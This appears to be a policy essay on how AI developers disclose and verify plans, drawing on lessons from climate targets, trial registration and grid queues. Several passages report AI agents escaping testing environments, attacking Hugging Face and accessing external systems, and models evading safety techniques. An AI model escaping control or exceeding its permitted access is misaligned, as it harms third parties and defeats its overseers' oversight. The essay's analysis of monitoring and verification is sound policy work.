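Critics often object that the safe harbor produces pages of warnings that protect the company and tell readers nothing. Anthropic's prospectus partly supports this. Boston 25 News reports that risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. The Los Angeles Times notes that Anthropic told investors it "cannot assure" them that it will achieve its purpose of benefiting humanity. An amended version from early November contains the sentence "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

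The last sentence would be true of any developer in any year, so it tells readers nothing about Anthropic. Others do better.

| What Anthropic wrote | Could it prove false? | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| No training run is guaranteed to succeed | No | Nothing specific to Anthropic |
| Safety measures "could slow our capability gains" | Hardly | The company sees a commercial cost in caution |
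| Its ability to measure alignment "may decline" | Hardly | Its models have already become better at evading some safety techniques |
| It delayed pretraining by more than a month | Yes | It gave up some time to protect its weights |

The most useful entries report events that had already happened, and courts encourage this. In 2021 the appeals court for California and neighbouring states let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, because its warnings about privacy and security failures did not mention a flaw it had already found in its social network. A company that warns of a risk may have to disclose that the risk has already occurred. This may be why Anthropic reported its delay next to the warning about slower progress.

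Courts have also criticized warnings that never change. In a 2010 case against American Express, the appeals court in New York found the company's warnings too vague, partly because the company had not changed them after learning of new problems with its investments. American Express still won by the second route, because the shareholders had not shown that its executives knew their forecast was false. The second route weakens the incentive to write good warnings, since a company with honest executives can win without them.

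Research on annual reports suggests that detailed risk warnings are more informative. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) counted the names, numbers, dates and places in companies' risk factors. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more of these details, and analysts were better able to judge how risky the companies were. The objection is therefore right about many individual sentences but not about warnings in general. Anthropic's warnings were informative enough for Radar Digital to pick out, on the day of the filing, the training delay and incidents in which four of the company's models had accessed external systems during security tests.

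These risk factors are still much less useful than a forecast. Readers could learn from them that safeguards might arrive late, but not how likely Anthropic thought this was or which safeguards it meant.

### Proposals for SEC disclosure on AI

In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which can recommend rules but not make them, proposed that companies define what they mean by AI and disclose how their boards oversee it. It also proposed that they report any effects of AI on their operations and customers that are important to investors. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, was sceptical of writing special rules for each new technology and argued that existing rules already require companies to disclose what matters to investors.

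The committee was mainly thinking of ordinary companies that use AI, such as a bank that uses it to approve loans. Its proposal would help investors tell real uses of AI from marketing, a problem over which the SEC has also brought court cases. But a developer could comply in full without disclosing when its next training run will start, what it expects the model to do or whether the safeguards are on schedule.

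A more useful reform would make the safe harbor depend on updating. A listed developer could keep its protection for a published start date or safeguard deadline only if it announced any important change within, say, four business days of deciding on it. In the January example, the chief executive who learned of the delay in December would have to disclose it then or lose her protection, regardless of where shareholders sued.

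However, a company could avoid the duty by never publishing a date. Anthropic announced its planned November start only after abandoning it, which suggests that this is easy. The SEC could require developers to publish dates, but its usual test is whether investors need the information. A training date that affects next year's revenue would probably meet that test, but a deadline for a safeguard against biological weapons might not, unless missing it would also cost the company money.

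## Plans compared with after-the-fact reports in climate, medicine and power

Outsiders can check a company's earnings forecast against audited results within months. They can also compare emissions targets, medical trial plans and power station plans with later reports, and researchers have made thousands of these comparisons. Nobody can do this for AI developers yet, because they have published few plans and have judged most of the outcomes themselves.

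### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

Companies mostly choose their own emissions targets. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of the large US companies in the S&P 500 disclosed a climate target in 2025, and that many of these targets are at risk. A typical target is to cut emissions by a certain percentage from their level in a base year by a target year. It may cover scope 1 emissions, which come directly from the company's operations, or scope 2 emissions, which come from producing the power it buys.

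Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020, using data from CDP, which surveys companies about climate every year. They kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

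A target counted as achieved if the company reported reaching it, as failed if the company was still reporting on it in 2021 but had not reached it, and as disappeared if the company stopped mentioning it before then without reaching it. Of the companies, 633 (61%) achieved their targets, 88 (8.5%) failed, and the targets of the other 320 (31%) disappeared.

The success rate depends heavily on how one counts those 320. It is 88% of companies if they are left out and 61% if they all count as misses. Some of the disappeared targets were for an absolute amount of emissions, so Jiang and colleagues could work out the results from the companies' published figures. Companies would have missed 63% of these targets. If the same share applied to all 320, the success rate would be about 72%.

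Some companies had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one for a later year. Finnair's financial statements did not mention its 2020 target when that year arrived, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). By then the airline had promised to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. Covid-19 explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% of the targets that disappeared did so in 2020.

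The targets companies missed were no more ambitious than the ones they met. A more likely reason for the failures is that companies lost very little by missing a target. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed, and only 26 of the reports acknowledged the failure. The media covered three of the failures. Share prices, environmental ratings, media sentiment and shareholder proposals did not change significantly after the failures, although the ratings and media sentiment had improved when companies announced their targets.

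The companies had admitted all three of the failures that reached the press. Shares in two of the companies, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, fell about 6% and 4% more than expected around the time of the headlines. These two cases suggest, though only weakly, that a company does better to drop a target quietly than to admit missing it.

Legal pressure may even encourage companies to drop targets. Targets disappeared more often in countries that require environmental disclosure. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies there may find it less damaging to drop a target than to report missing it. They also consider whether companies elsewhere were less truthful about meeting theirs.

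#### Errors in the emissions reports

All of this rests on the companies' self-reported emissions figures, which contain many errors. Researchers at Harvard Business School found that 74% of S&P 500 companies revised their emissions data at least once between 2010 and 2020, according to Harvard Kennedy School. Most of the revisions were upward. *Emissions Dissonance* compares companies' reports with estimates that draw on more than 300 satellites and thousands of other sensors. It suggests that company reporting may be necessary for policy but is unlikely ever to be sufficient.

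Accounting Today's *Corporate greenhouse gas numbers don’t always add up* reports that Shell gave its 2016 scope 1 emissions as 70 million tons, but its regional figures added up to 70.6 million. Shell said that it rounds its numbers. Schiemann, one of the researchers who found the mismatch, replied that rounding errors should fall equally in both directions.

An error of 20% in reported emissions can make a missed target look met. Suppose a company emitted 100 units in its base year, promised a 24% cut and reports 76 units in the final year. If the final figure is 20% too low, the company emitted 95 units and cut its emissions by only 5%. But if it understated the base year by the same proportion, the errors cancel out and the cut really was 24%. A consistent error therefore distorts the reported cut less than a change of method between the two dates. In a Deloitte analysis of UK companies'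 sustainability disclosures, changes of method accounted for 44% of the corrections to earlier figures and mistakes for 29%, according to FM magazine's *Sustainability disclosures*.

Researchers can check companies' voluntary figures against those they must report by law. Stanny (2018), in *Reliability and Comparability of GHG Disclosures to the CDP*, compared the two for large US electric utilities. The voluntary totals should have been larger, but for some companies they were smaller.

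Mandatory reporting can also change what companies do. US power companies lowered carbon dioxide emission rates at plants that had to report publicly, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Mandatory Public Reporting Reduced Carbon Dioxide Emission Rates of U.S. Power Plants*. When companies also owned exempt plants, the rates at those plants rose.

### Registered trials and published results

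Researchers are supposed to name a medical trial's primary outcome and any secondary outcomes before it begins. The primary outcome is the main measure they will use to judge the treatment. Suppose they test a useless drug on 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. At least one outcome will look like a success in about 64% of such trials (1 − 0.95²⁰), so researchers who can pick the primary outcome afterwards can report a success that often.

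In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with the trial's protocol or, if none was available, with its pre-trial register entry, and found discrepancies in 58 trials (87%). The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without disclosing that these were new.

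Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the researchers declared the change in their paper, because there are often good reasons to change a plan. They also disclosed adding two measures that were not in their own project's protocol.

All five journals had endorsed a guideline that requires authors to declare such changes. Goldacre and colleagues sent them a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Some editors seemed not to know that the guideline allows declared changes. The failure occurred mainly because the journals did not enforce a rule they had publicly endorsed.

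#### What a time-stamped register does

A trial register keeps a dated copy of each plan, but researchers can update the entry later. Suppose a team registers pain after six months as its primary outcome, changes this to three months during the trial, and publishes the three-month result. The paper will match the current entry, so readers will find the change only if they check the older version.

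*Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) compares papers from trials at German university medical centres with the latest and older versions of the trials' registry entries. In a sample of 292 trials, 55% had changed a primary outcome at some point, and 23% had made a major change, such as adding or dropping one. In 14% of the sample, the paper matched the latest entry, and the change was visible only in the older versions. The paper disclosed the change for two of the 161 trials that had one.

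The date of the first entry matters too. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* compares 559 published trials with their register entries and finds that researchers had registered 92 only after the study was over. Another 74 had no clear primary outcome in the register. Those entries are no use for checking a plan, and neither is the November start date that Anthropic gave for its training run when it announced the delay.

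### Results that the law requires

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of certain clinical trials (the companies or institutions in charge of them) to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the national register, within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, can fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for each late trial.

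DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the whole register and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of these trials, and on time or late for 64%. Trials run by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31%.

DeVito and colleagues suggest that sponsors ignored the law because nobody enforced it. The record since then fits this explanation. In March 2026 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about missing results, and estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the law had no results posted (FDA, 2026). Since 2013 the agency had sent 232 preliminary warnings and eight formal notices but had not fined anyone, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical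 trial data*.

Even a weakly enforced law may have increased reporting. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* covers trials that almost never had a legal duty to post results there, and about 90% of them had no results posted. The comparison is rough, because these universities may have published their results elsewhere.

Sponsors comply much better with reporting rules when they need a regulator's approval. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examines the trials behind new approvals of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Sponsors had posted results for all 41 trials covered by the reporting law, but for only 10 of the 101 others. A company applying for approval has to certify that it has met its reporting duties, so it has a strong reason to post the results, and the FDA can check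 them when it reviews the application.

### Power stations waiting for a connection

A US company that wants to connect a power station to the grid must ask the grid operator to study what the connection would require. Its request joins a queue and, if it succeeds, the company and the operator eventually sign an interconnection agreement. At the end of 2025, requests in these queues totaled 2,061 gigawatts (GW), according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures reported by the American Public Power Association.

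Most of the power capacity that companies ask to connect to the grid is never built. Of the capacity requested between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025, companies had withdrawn 75%, and the rest was still undecided. Even after signing an agreement, companies withdraw more than 40% of the capacity it covers.

Many projects fail for ordinary reasons, such as a missing permit or the cost of upgrading the grid. But Clean Power Press (2025) also describes how companies could hold a place in the queue with very little money at stake, and so block others that were ready to build. A company might apply for several sites while intending to build on only one.

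#### How fees and milestones filter plans

If a finished project is worth V to a company, and the company loses f by applying and then withdrawing, a place in the queue is worth having roughly when the chance of building is above f/V. For a project worth $20 million, that threshold is 0.5% if the company would lose $100,000 and 10% if it would lose $2 million. The higher fee removes the most speculative plans without anyone having to judge them, though it may also keep out a small company with a good project and little cash.

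In July 2023 the federal energy regulator ordered grid operators to study projects in groups and give priority to those ready to go ahead. In 2025 companies withdrew 733 GW from the queues and added 481 GW, while 50 GW began operating, according to Interconnection.fyi, a data company whose totals differ somewhat from the laboratory's. Market conditions caused some of the withdrawals and the new rules may have caused others, but the laboratory thinks it is too early to judge the rules' full effect.

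A power project's progress is a better guide to when it will start producing power than the date on its application. Nearly 600 GW of projects list 2026 as their first year of production, according to *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends* by the energy data company Enverus. Enverus expects most of the capacity that comes online that year to come from the 95 GW already under construction.

Plans for the next few months are more reliable still, since by that stage companies have spent most of the money and solved most of the problems. S&P Global reports that about 74% of the battery projects due in the first quarter of 2026 came online in that quarter, and that four delayed facilities accounted for much of the shortfall.

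### Is the later report more reliable than the plan?

One reason to trust reports over plans is that they describe events that have already happened and can be checked. Checking works best for power stations, because a plant either feeds electricity into the grid or it doesn't. Even so, S&P Global's count of battery capacity includes some plants that are connected but have not begun commercial operation, so "online" still needs a definition.

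Publicly checkable facts are of little use unless someone checks them. In *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020) compared the results that large, late-stage trials posted on the register with those in their papers, all published in prominent journals. The two accounts differed in at least one respect for 74% of the trials.

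Reports can also be late or missing. More than a third of the trials in DeVito and colleagues' study had posted no results. Governments sometimes cause delays. The US Environmental Protection Agency has moved the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions from March 2026 to March 2027 while it considers abolishing most of the programme, according to the National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026).

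A report can be selective even if every number in it is correct. *Strategic environmental disclosure* found that companies reporting emissions cuts to a voluntary US government registry had, as a group, increased their total emissions.

Reports are probably still more accurate than plans about the things they cover. Shell's two totals for 2016 differed by less than 1%, while the plans that entered grid queues between 2000 and 2020 totaled more than seven times the capacity that was running by the end of 2025. But a small mismatch at one company doesn't show that emissions reports are generally accurate, and any advantage reports have over plans shrinks if we count missing reports as failures.

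Readers also need the plan to judge the report. Goldacre and colleagues could see that a paper had left out an outcome only because the researchers had written it down beforehand. If an AI developer publishes the results of five safety tests in a system card, outsiders can't tell whether it ran eight and left three out unless the developer listed its tests before training.

### What carries over to AI developers

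The table compares plans in the three sectors with those of AI developers.

| | Emissions targets | Medical trials | Grid queues | AI developers' plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable plans | More than 1,000 companies | Thousands of trials | Thousands of projects | A handful |
| Who holds a dated copy | CDP | A public register | The grid operator | Usually only the company |
| Unit | Tons of greenhouse gas | Each trial names its own | Gigawatts | Dates and computing power; none for ability |
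| Who judges the outcome | The company | Outsiders who compare documents | Anyone who can see whether the plant connects | Usually the company |
| Cost of dropping a plan | Almost none | Almost none | Fees and deposits | Mostly embarrassment |

A dated copy held by an outside party would be the easiest feature to adopt. Anthropic's archive of old goals is a start, but the company controls it. An independent group could keep a register of every developer's public statements without the developers' help.

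Checking developers' statements is practical because there are few developers. Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours for each trial. At that rate, if twelve developers each made ten gradable statements a year, one person could check all 120 in at most 840 hours, which is less than half a working year. But a dozen companies are too few to produce the kind of success rate that Jiang and colleagues calculated from more than a thousand.

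The register would be more useful if it also recorded when developers say nothing about their plans. Jiang and colleagues could detect targets that companies had stopped reporting, such as one present in 2017 and missing in 2019, because CDP asks companies the same questions every year. A similar survey could ask each AI developer every quarter when its next large training run will start and which safeguards it expects to have ready. Many would probably decline to answer, but readers could at least see which developers had stopped answering.

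#### Deposits

Queue fees would be harder to copy for AI. Kolt and colleagues suggest something similar, a deposit that developers get back as they report in good faith. But a power company pays to join a queue because it can't connect its plant to the grid without a place there. A developer needs no such place to train a model, so if it had to pay a deposit whenever it announced a training run, it would probably stop announcing them.

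Milestones work better than fees for judging AI plans, because readers can apply them without charging anyone. Readers can trust a start date more once the chips are installed, and a release date more once pretraining is over.

#### Speed and secrecy

A year is a reasonable deadline for reporting trial results but far too long for AI. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models only a few months old, so a report that arrived after a year would often describe a model that most customers had stopped using. Because AI advances quickly, developers also have more good reasons to change a plan partway through. Like medical researchers, they should be free to do so as long as they declare the changes.

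Medicine deals with secrecy in part by letting a trial's sponsor delay reporting its results while still requiring it to register its plan at the start. A sponsor can get permission for a delay if, for example, the FDA has not yet approved the product, and DeVito and colleagues found 666 trials with such a delay. AI developers tend to do the opposite, keeping the plan secret and publishing results when they release the model.

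A developer would give rivals much less useful information by publishing its planned safety tests, and the results that would count as failures, than by publishing a start date or a compute figure. If describing a test would reveal a dangerous method, the developer could give that part to a government or an auditor instead of publishing it.

#### The missing unit

AI has no standard unit like the ton of carbon dioxide, so claims such as "more capable" and "low risk" are hard to compare between companies or between two models from the same company. A shared unit would help, but medical trial reports can be checked without one. One trial may measure blood pressure and another survival, but Goldacre and colleagues could grade 97 primary and 818 secondary outcomes because each team had named its own measures in advance. An AI developer could likewise state, before training starts, that it expects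 its next model to complete fewer than 10% of a named set of hacking tasks without human help. Outsiders could grade that forecast even if no other company used the same tasks.

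## Laws and outside checks on statements about planned systems

The main AI laws in the United States and the European Union don't require a developer to publish a forecast like that before training. Some rules cover systems that a company has not finished or even started, but the information mostly goes to a government office.

### Rules that reach planned systems

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule for any company that "engages in, or plans, within six months, to engage in" a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule would also have covered companies planning to acquire a very large computing cluster. Each company would have notified the department every quarter and then answered questions about its plans, security and test results. After a company had reported once, it would have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters if it had nothing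 more to report, which would have helped the department distinguish companies with no new plans from those that had failed to report them.

The answers would have been confidential. The department relied on the Defense Production Act, under which a wilful failure to report can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. It was acting on an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the rule, so the rule never took effect.

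#### The EU's notice and its request for forecasts

A similar duty is in force in the EU. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets this condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". A company that decides on 1 March to start such a run on 1 June would have until 15 March to notify the Commission, about 11 weeks before the run starts.

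The threshold is low by current standards. A company running 50,000 chips at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each would cross it on the sixth day of training. The Commission therefore learns that another large model is coming, but not necessarily how large. It doesn't have to publish the notices, but it does have to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets.

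Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking these duties or giving misleading answers to its questions. A company that gives honest notice and then cancels the run has done nothing wrong. Late notice is harder to prove, because only internal documents can show when a company knew it would cross the threshold.

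The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, goes further by requiring forecasts of risk. Signatories that divide a severe risk into tiers must estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions.

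If a company estimated under the Code that it had a 30% chance of reaching the next cybersecurity tier by June, anyone who saw the estimate could calculate its Brier score in July. But the estimates go to the Commission's AI Office, and signatories need to publish only a summary of their safety frameworks, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Code does not penalize honest estimates that turn out wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta has refused.

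#### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bans developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban does not apply to good-faith statements that were "reasonable under the circumstances".

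It is unclear how far SB 53's ban applies to statements about planned systems. The law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company could argue that the ban does not cover claims about the dangers of a model it hasn't started training. Claims about safeguards it is preparing would be harder to exclude, because they concern how the company manages risk.

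Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public can't get these summaries through a records request. The summaries may cover a model months before its release, but developers don't have to mention the next training run in them.

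Illinois is due to add audits from 2028. An auditor with access to a company's records could check whether the company had started work on a promised safeguard. An audit of existing practices would not by itself establish when the next model will be released.

| Rule | What it covers | Who sees it | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed US rule | Large runs and clusters planned within six months | Commerce Department | Never took effect |
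| EU AI Act | Notice that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations | European Commission | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Code of Practice | Estimated date of the next risk tier | AI Office; perhaps a public summary | No penalty for an honest miss |
| SB 53, false statements | Claims about catastrophic risk and its management | Anyone | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers, with a good-faith exception |
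| SB 53, internal use | Summaries of risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |

### Whether a legal duty is enough

The EU has also required developers to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reviewed the five summaries they could find in March 2026. Four met the legal standard, including those from Hugging Face and Swiss AI, but the one for Microsoft's Phi model did not. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary that followed the Commission's template. Since small research teams can write these summaries, the largest companies should be able to as well.

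Developers have until August 2027 to write summaries for models that were already on the market when the duty began, but all three companies had released new models since then. They had a better excuse, at least legally, in that the Commission could not yet fine anyone, so the March count shows how the largest developers treated a duty that nobody could enforce. By December 2026 the Commission had had the power to fine them for only four months, too short a time to judge whether it works.

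Anyone can see that a company hasn't published a summary, but only the Commission can tell when it hasn't been notified of a planned run, and only if it already suspects that the run exists. However, companies may be more willing to disclose information to a regulator in confidence than to publish it where rivals and copyright lawyers can read it.

#### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the state that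 it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but has refused to describe all the incidents in detail.

No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has engaged constructively with the state, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53, although an unfair competition claim can rest on breaches of other laws. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation. The total would be $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI, if a court counted 80 incidents as violations, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. The state also wants a court order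 requiring OpenAI to monitor its models and secure its test environments, which may matter more than the money.

California's suit concerns what OpenAI said about its treatment of unreleased models. Outsiders could not check these statements at the time. California sued four months after the attack, so even a win would correct the statements too late to help Hugging Face.

### When developers should have to report

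Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks it would be a mistake for legislators to tie new disclosure duties to a model's release, which is when companies publish system cards. Companies are in a hurry just before a release, so staff would do the extra work badly, and safety researchers would waste time rushing it. He also thinks that most of the risk probably comes from internal use, which starts earlier. By the release date, someone may already have stolen the model. A rule tied to releases may also give people the false impression that an unreleased model is safe.

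Greenblatt would prefer reports every quarter, or within a month or so of a release. He would also require companies to report on any internal model considerably more capable than their public ones, once staff have used it for longer than a set period. He would let companies delay publication by a few months to reveal less about upcoming products.

He is much less keen on requiring a report before each training run or internal launch. He thinks the rush would be worse, the rules would become complicated, and companies would resist publishing information about unreleased models. His argument therefore supports regular disclosure between releases more than notice of every run.

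With quarterly reports, readers must judge a new model partly by evidence about an older one. Greenblatt accepts this while progress is reasonably slow, provided that a company's safeguards are good enough for any model it has a reasonable chance of training in the next six months or so. The company can show this only by forecasting what it might train, so if a report covered only existing models, readers couldn't tell whether the safety margin was large enough. If AI began to speed up its own development, six months of progress might be too much to prepare for, and companies would have to report more often.

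SB 53's summaries of internal risk already follow a schedule like the one Greenblatt wants. The main difference is that the public doesn't see them.

### What outsiders can check before or during a run

Satellite images and power permits show roughly how much electricity a data centre can use, which limits the size of any training run there. Suppose a site has 300 megawatts and each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. The site can then run 200,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, together they would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ in 90 days. If a company announced a run of 2 × 10²⁷ operations there, outsiders could work out that it would take more than nine months.

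Satellite images could not show whether the training run had started, because a chip answering customers' questions looks the same from space as one training a new model. A company's computing capacity is good evidence that it could carry out a plan, but poor evidence of whether it will.

The developer's logs record how much computing power a training run has used. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider's logs record part of this too, and an inspector could compare the two. The developer could also save copies of the weights during training, and the inspector could rerun a short stretch of training between two copies to see whether the results roughly match. These checks would help verify a compute figure during the run or soon after it, but not before.

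Internal schedules are the best evidence of a company's plans, and for those an outsider has to be let in.

#### The evaluators now in place

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started giving the outside evaluator METR employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

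Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material.

Other evaluators have weaker terms than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic's arrangements with SecureBio and with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, are at an early stage, and it is talking to Hugging Face. Anthropic also plans a middle level of access, at which evaluators would see less than METR does but could publish without approval, subject to redactions similar to those for METR.

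Anthropic cites compute and training information as an example of what it can't share with the public, and offers evaluators deep access instead. METR could use that access to confirm that a published start date matches the internal schedule, without publishing the schedule. It could estimate the computing power from the number of chips and hours, without seeing the architecture. Anthropic has promised METR freedom to publish on risks, incidents and practices, but a missed start date may not fall under any of these. An explicit right to report whether the company's public statements about its plans match its internal records would remove that doubt.

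Anthropic chose its own evaluators, as OpenAI does, and experts have told Reuters that this threatens the evaluators' independence. The same week, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although one person familiar with the talks thought Anthropic had recently become more open. METR had just proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. CNA's account covers both the talks and the proposal.

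Evaluators who test only a finished model are too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. Apollo tests AI models for a living and hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if this conclusion were accepted. Apollo is still right about the timing, since one of the models involved in the attack had not been released.

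### The proposals of November 2026

#### Amodei's five principles

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei described Anthropic's measures as first steps towards a framework he wants Congress to make law. The table lists his five principles, as Mathur summarizes them, and what outsiders would need in order to check whether a company followed each one.

| Amodei's proposal | What would make it checkable |
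|---|---|
| Companies assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally | A regulator gets the assessment before the run, with named tests and expected results |
| Agencies or licensed testers examine models, and regulators can block a run or a release | Advance notice of runs, and a public record of decisions |
| Evaluators work inside companies with employee-like access | A list of what they could not see and which requests the company refused |
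| A much more capable model waits 60 to 90 days before helping to improve later ones | A fixed event that starts the clock, and logs of which model did which research |
| Companies may not pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety | A pass mark for both the model and the safeguards, set before training |

The waiting period would be the easiest to check if the law defined "much more capable". A company could make ten small updates, each 3% better than the last on some agreed test. None of them would look like a big advance, but the tenth would be 34% better than the original. To prevent this, regulators would have to compare each model with the last one that went through a waiting period.

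Risk assessments would be the hardest. Mowshowitz supports requiring them, but doubts that anyone could specify one that xAI, Meta or even Anthropic couldn't game if it wanted to. Greenblatt's worry about rushed paperwork also applies, because Amodei wants an assessment before every frontier training run. A short form completed before the run, with a few predictions that outsiders could grade later, would be quicker to write than a long report and harder to game.

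Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He opposes any rule that would protect a company from liability merely because it complied with AI legislation. If Congress agrees, a developer that files its assessment on time could still face a suit like California's.

Some critics think these measures are far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that AI safety experts expect Amodei's proposal won't stop the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". A ban might well be safer, but it would need forecasts even more than Amodei's plan does, because someone would have to judge before training whether people could control the resulting system.

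#### OpenAI's common limits

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers promise not to cross shared limits until they can better understand and monitor AI. He wants to base the limits on measurements including perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. One milestone he suggests is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes as it works, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). He thinks this is urgent because AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, Business Standard reports.

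Pachocki did not specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went a little further in a post described by Anews, proposing that the first threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. An outsider could check this by planting a set number of hidden misdeeds in a model's work and requiring the developer's monitoring to catch, say, 99% of them.

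A limit on perplexity has an advantage over most capability limits because developers can forecast perplexity fairly accurately from smaller models. A company could state the perplexity it expects before a training run, and an evaluator could compare the forecast with the result.

The measure has serious weaknesses, several of which Pachocki lists himself, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Developers use different test texts, and nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach. The measure also doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, so a company could stay within the limit while reinforcement learning made its models much more dangerous.

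OpenAI's published scores were measured on its internal code, so outsiders can't reproduce them. Even on a shared text, scores depend on how a model divides the text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, with a loss of 0.19 per character. If the first uses tokens of four characters and the second uses tokens of three, their losses per token are 0.76 and 0.57, and only the second falls below a limit of 0.7 per token.

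A company close to this limit would also have a new reason to cheat, because it would want a bad score, unlike on most tests. It could get one by leaving out training data that resembled the test. An independent body could make this harder by keeping a large and varied text secret, measuring loss per character, and testing copies of the model at several points during training. Tests of hacking and other dangerous skills would still be needed to cover what perplexity misses.

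OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. That disadvantage gives every developer a reason to want proof that the others are keeping to the limit. Pachocki conceded that publishing OpenAI's scores gives competitors a clearer picture of its position, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more important. This weakens the usual argument that such figures are too valuable to reveal. But The Vanguard USA reported that neither his post nor TechCrunch's report on it mentioned another developer agreeing to the limits.

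### Whether penalties make companies say less

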